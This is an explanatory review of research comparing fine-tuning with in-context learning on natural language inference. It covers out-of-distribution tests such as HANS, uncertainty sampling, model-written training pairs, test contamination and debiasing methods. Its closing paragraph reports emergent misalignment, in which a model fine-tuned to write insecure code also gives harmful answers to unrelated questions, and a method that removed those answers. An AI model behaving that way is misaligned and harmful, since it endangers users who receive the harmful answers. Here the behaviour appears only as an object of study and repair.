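*In-context learning* means giving a model examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Several studies had found that it generalises better than fine-tuning, but Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected that these studies had compared large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones. Their own experiments used the same OPT models for both methods, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each method 16 examples from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller NLI dataset. They tested OOD generalisation on the word-overlap part of HANS.

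For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on HANS by 12 points when the examples came from RTE and by 9 points when they came from MNLI. For a model with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuning scored 2 points lower than in-context learning with RTE examples and the same with MNLI examples.

These results also depended on which saved version of a model the researchers picked. When they chose by in-domain accuracy, only the largest fine-tuned models did well on HANS. Choosing by accuracy on HANS made some smaller models look good too. Fifty HANS examples were enough to make this choice, since accuracy on them correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full set. Writing 50 NLI pairs would cost about $20, at 40 cents per pair.

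Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, got the opposite result on a different kind of test. They gave invented facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked for conclusions that follow, such as that glon are less dangerous than femp. On a set of facts about fictional celebrities, the model got almost none of the reversed questions right after fine-tuning, but nearly all of them when the facts were in its prompt.

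New training data largely closed this gap. The researchers had a language model rephrase and reverse the original facts and draw further inferences from them, then added its output to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often matched or beat in-context learning.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute the conflicting findings partly to unequal model sizes and numbers of examples, and to fine-tuning that stopped too soon. They taught 18 open models artificial languages defined by grammars and tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than similar ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on the language the model had learned, but the two methods did equally well on related languages. On MNLI, fine-tuning generalised better, as it had for Mosbach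 and colleagues.

The models' different starting points may explain much of the remaining conflict. With MNLI examples in the prompt, most of the OPT models did little better on HANS than they would have by always giving the most common label, so fine-tuning had little existing ability to damage. Gemini 2.0 Flash could already do NLI well. Training on one dataset can teach a weak model the task, but it may narrow a strong model's grasp of the task to the version in that dataset.

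### Choosing harder training examples

Stacey and colleagues tried to limit the loss without using more than 10,000 examples. Their best selection method, *uncertainty sampling*, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on 10,000 random SNLI pairs.
2. Have it label another 10,000 pairs, and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Take the 500 pairs with the highest entropy for each of the three labels, and put them in place of 1,500 random pairs from the original sample.
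4. Fine-tune the original model again on the new mixture.

Entropy is

H = − Σ_k p_k · log p_k

where p_k is the probability the model gives to label k. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. A confident prediction has low entropy even when it is wrong. The method therefore passes over many pairs on which the model confidently disagrees with the label, often because the label is wrong. It needs the model's probabilities, which only GPT-4o-mini's interface supplied.

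The alternative of adding pairs that the model gets wrong, as several debiasing methods do, did not help on the hard sets. When the researchers inspected 50 of these pairs, they judged 54% of the labels to be errors, compared with 24% for uncertainty sampling and 4% for ordinary SNLI. Label errors probably become a bigger problem for this approach as models improve, because fewer of the models' apparent mistakes are real. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI predictions by Llama 3.1 405B, focusing on those that counted as wrong, and found some ambiguity in every example.

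Over five runs, uncertainty sampling raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the hard sets from 59.6% to 61.1%. Over 20 runs, the gain was 0.9 points and statistically significant. But about four-fifths of that gain came from COPA-NLI, which rose from 56.5% to 60.9%. The other five sets gained an average of 0.2 points.

The gain disappeared when the researchers kept only uncertain pairs that the model had labelled correctly, or when they replaced 3,000 pairs instead of 1,500. Replacing 4,500 pairs gave a smaller gain on the hard sets but raised the average on the easier ones from 79.6% to 81.3%.

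### Writing harder training examples

The other approach replaced 1,500 SNLI pairs with pairs written by a language model. The new pairs covered 51 topics and settings, such as railways, legal contracts and conversations in a pub. In the simple version, the premise and hypothesis were one sentence each. In the "long and complex" version, the premise had four sentences, and most of the instructions required a hypothesis that drew on two of them. For one kind of contradiction, the hypothesis had to conflict with one sentence and mention something related to another.

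The researchers checked the labels by having the model label each pair eight times and keeping only the pairs on which all eight answers agreed. For the complex pairs, this filtering raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the hard sets from 58.6% to 60.9%. The researchers judged 12% of the remaining labels for these pairs to be wrong, compared with 4% for the simple pairs.

Each cell gives average accuracy on the hard sets, then on the easier ones.

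| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 64.8 / 83.0 | 76.9 / 79.2 | not reported |
| 10,000 SNLI pairs | 59.6 / 79.6 | 65.9 / 81.4 | 59.5 / 82.5 |
| With uncertain SNLI pairs | 61.1 / 80.3 | not possible | not possible |
| With simple generated pairs | 58.8 / 83.3 | 64.4 / 83.6 | 56.5 / 83.6 |
| With complex generated pairs | 60.9 / 82.2 | 68.7 / 83.5 | 58.2 / 83.8 |

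Simple generated pairs helped all three models on the easier test sets but hurt them on the hard ones. Complex pairs helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on both, but not Command R, which was trained on pairs written by GPT-4o-mini. Matching the topics to the test set made little difference. Generated pairs in MNLI's own training genres gave 87.8% on its matched set, and pairs on other topics gave 87.9%.

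The best repaired models still did worse on the hard sets than the same models without fine-tuning, at 68.7% against 76.9% for Gemini and 61.1% against 64.8% for GPT-4o-mini. The repair recovered just over a quarter of the loss in each case. On the easier sets, the repaired Gemini model was four points better than the original, but the repaired GPT-4o-mini was almost three points worse, at 80.3% against 83.0%. Only the versions of GPT-4o-mini trained with generated pairs returned to about the original level on the easier sets. Fine-tuning therefore makes sense for text that resembles the training data, or where step-by-step reasoning would cost too much. For harder and less familiar text, these results favour leaving the model as it is and giving it a few worked examples.

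The benefit also depends on the training dataset. When GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on MNLI, which is more varied than SNLI, complex pairs and uncertainty sampling each raised its average on the hard sets by about 1.5 points but hardly changed it on the easier sets.

### Had the models seen the tests?

Companies rarely disclose their training data, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the models they used may have seen some of the test sets. This could inflate the language models' lead over encoders. It could also exaggerate the harm from fine-tuning, if fine-tuning made a model forget memorised answers.

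Where researchers can inspect the training data, they have found little sign that models score well because they have already seen the test examples. Madaan and colleagues marked test examples that shared eight-token sequences with the pretraining data of their own two models, then compared accuracy with and without those examples. Accuracy on SNLI, MNLI and HANS was virtually the same. Nearly all of ANLI shared some text with the pretraining data, which left too few clean examples for a reliable comparison at the strictest setting. This overlap probably comes from the premises, which writers took from public sources. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found only 1% to 4% of the longer MNLI and ANLI hypotheses in the public data behind the OLMo models. Both checks detect only exact matches, so they would miss a paraphrased copy.

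Memorisation also doesn't explain the pattern of losses well. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost the most accuracy on INLI, which came out in 2025, probably too late for the model to have trained on it.

The models' age is a more serious limit. The tested version of GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and no published study seems to have repeated these fine-tuning experiments on the leading commercial models of late 2026. Newer models have less to gain from fine-tuning. In tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MNLI without fine-tuning or step-by-step reasoning, compared with 87.8% for a RoBERTa-base model fine-tuned on MNLI. It averaged 75.2% on ANLI, compared with 56.1% for a larger RoBERTa model trained on ANLI.

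All eight language models in that study also correctly labelled 93% to 98% of the new pairs without known cues. They can evidently draw these fairly easy inferences without a shortcut, even though they still use MNLI's cues when words are missing.

### Debiasing open-weight language models

Anyone can change the training loss of an open-weight model, because its parameters are public. Some research still applies the older debiasing methods to encoders. In 2026, for example, Ravuru and Srivastava tested product of experts on BERT. In some HANS examples, the hypothesis repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it. The debiased model classified only 15% of these correctly.

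For language models, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, describe the bias in words. They write one statement of the right principle and one of a misleading rule, then train with the loss

L = L₀ + λ · (L₊ − γ · L₋)

L₀ is the ordinary loss on an example, L₊ is the loss when the right principle is placed before the example, and L₋ is the loss when the misleading rule is placed there instead. The settings λ and γ control the strength of the added terms. Subtracting L₋ discourages the model from reaching the correct answer while following the misleading rule.

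In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among five diagnoses for a patient. Some training examples included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. When the suggestions in the test were misleading, accuracy was 37.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 45.2% with the new loss. Accuracy without suggestions also rose, from 65.8% to 68.2%. Training on all three versions of each example without the minus sign in the loss gave 40.9% on misleading suggestions, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on the minus sign. Like a bias-only model, the method requires someone to know the shortcut in advance so that they can describe it.

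Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, leave the training alone and partly undo it afterwards. For each matrix of parameters, they compute the change that fine-tuning made and split it into components, from the largest to the smallest:

W_tuned − W_original = Σ_i σ_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

Here σ_i is the size of component i, and u_i and v_i are its directions. The method keeps only the largest 5% to 20% of the components and adds them back to the original parameters. In three models with up to 7 billion parameters, this reduced the accuracy gap between examples where a shortcut works and examples where it fails. The reduction ranged from 23% on MNLI to 68% on a dataset of toxic comments, and accuracy fell by less than two points.

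The method doesn't need a description of the shortcut, but choosing how many components to keep did require one, because the researchers picked the number that worked best for each model and dataset on test data balanced between the two groups of examples. They also can't say how much of the improvement comes from removing the shortcut and how much from moving the model back towards its original state. Given what fine-tuning did to Gemini, the second effect could be useful on its own.

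A related method intervenes during fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea of shortcuts to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the method removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task.
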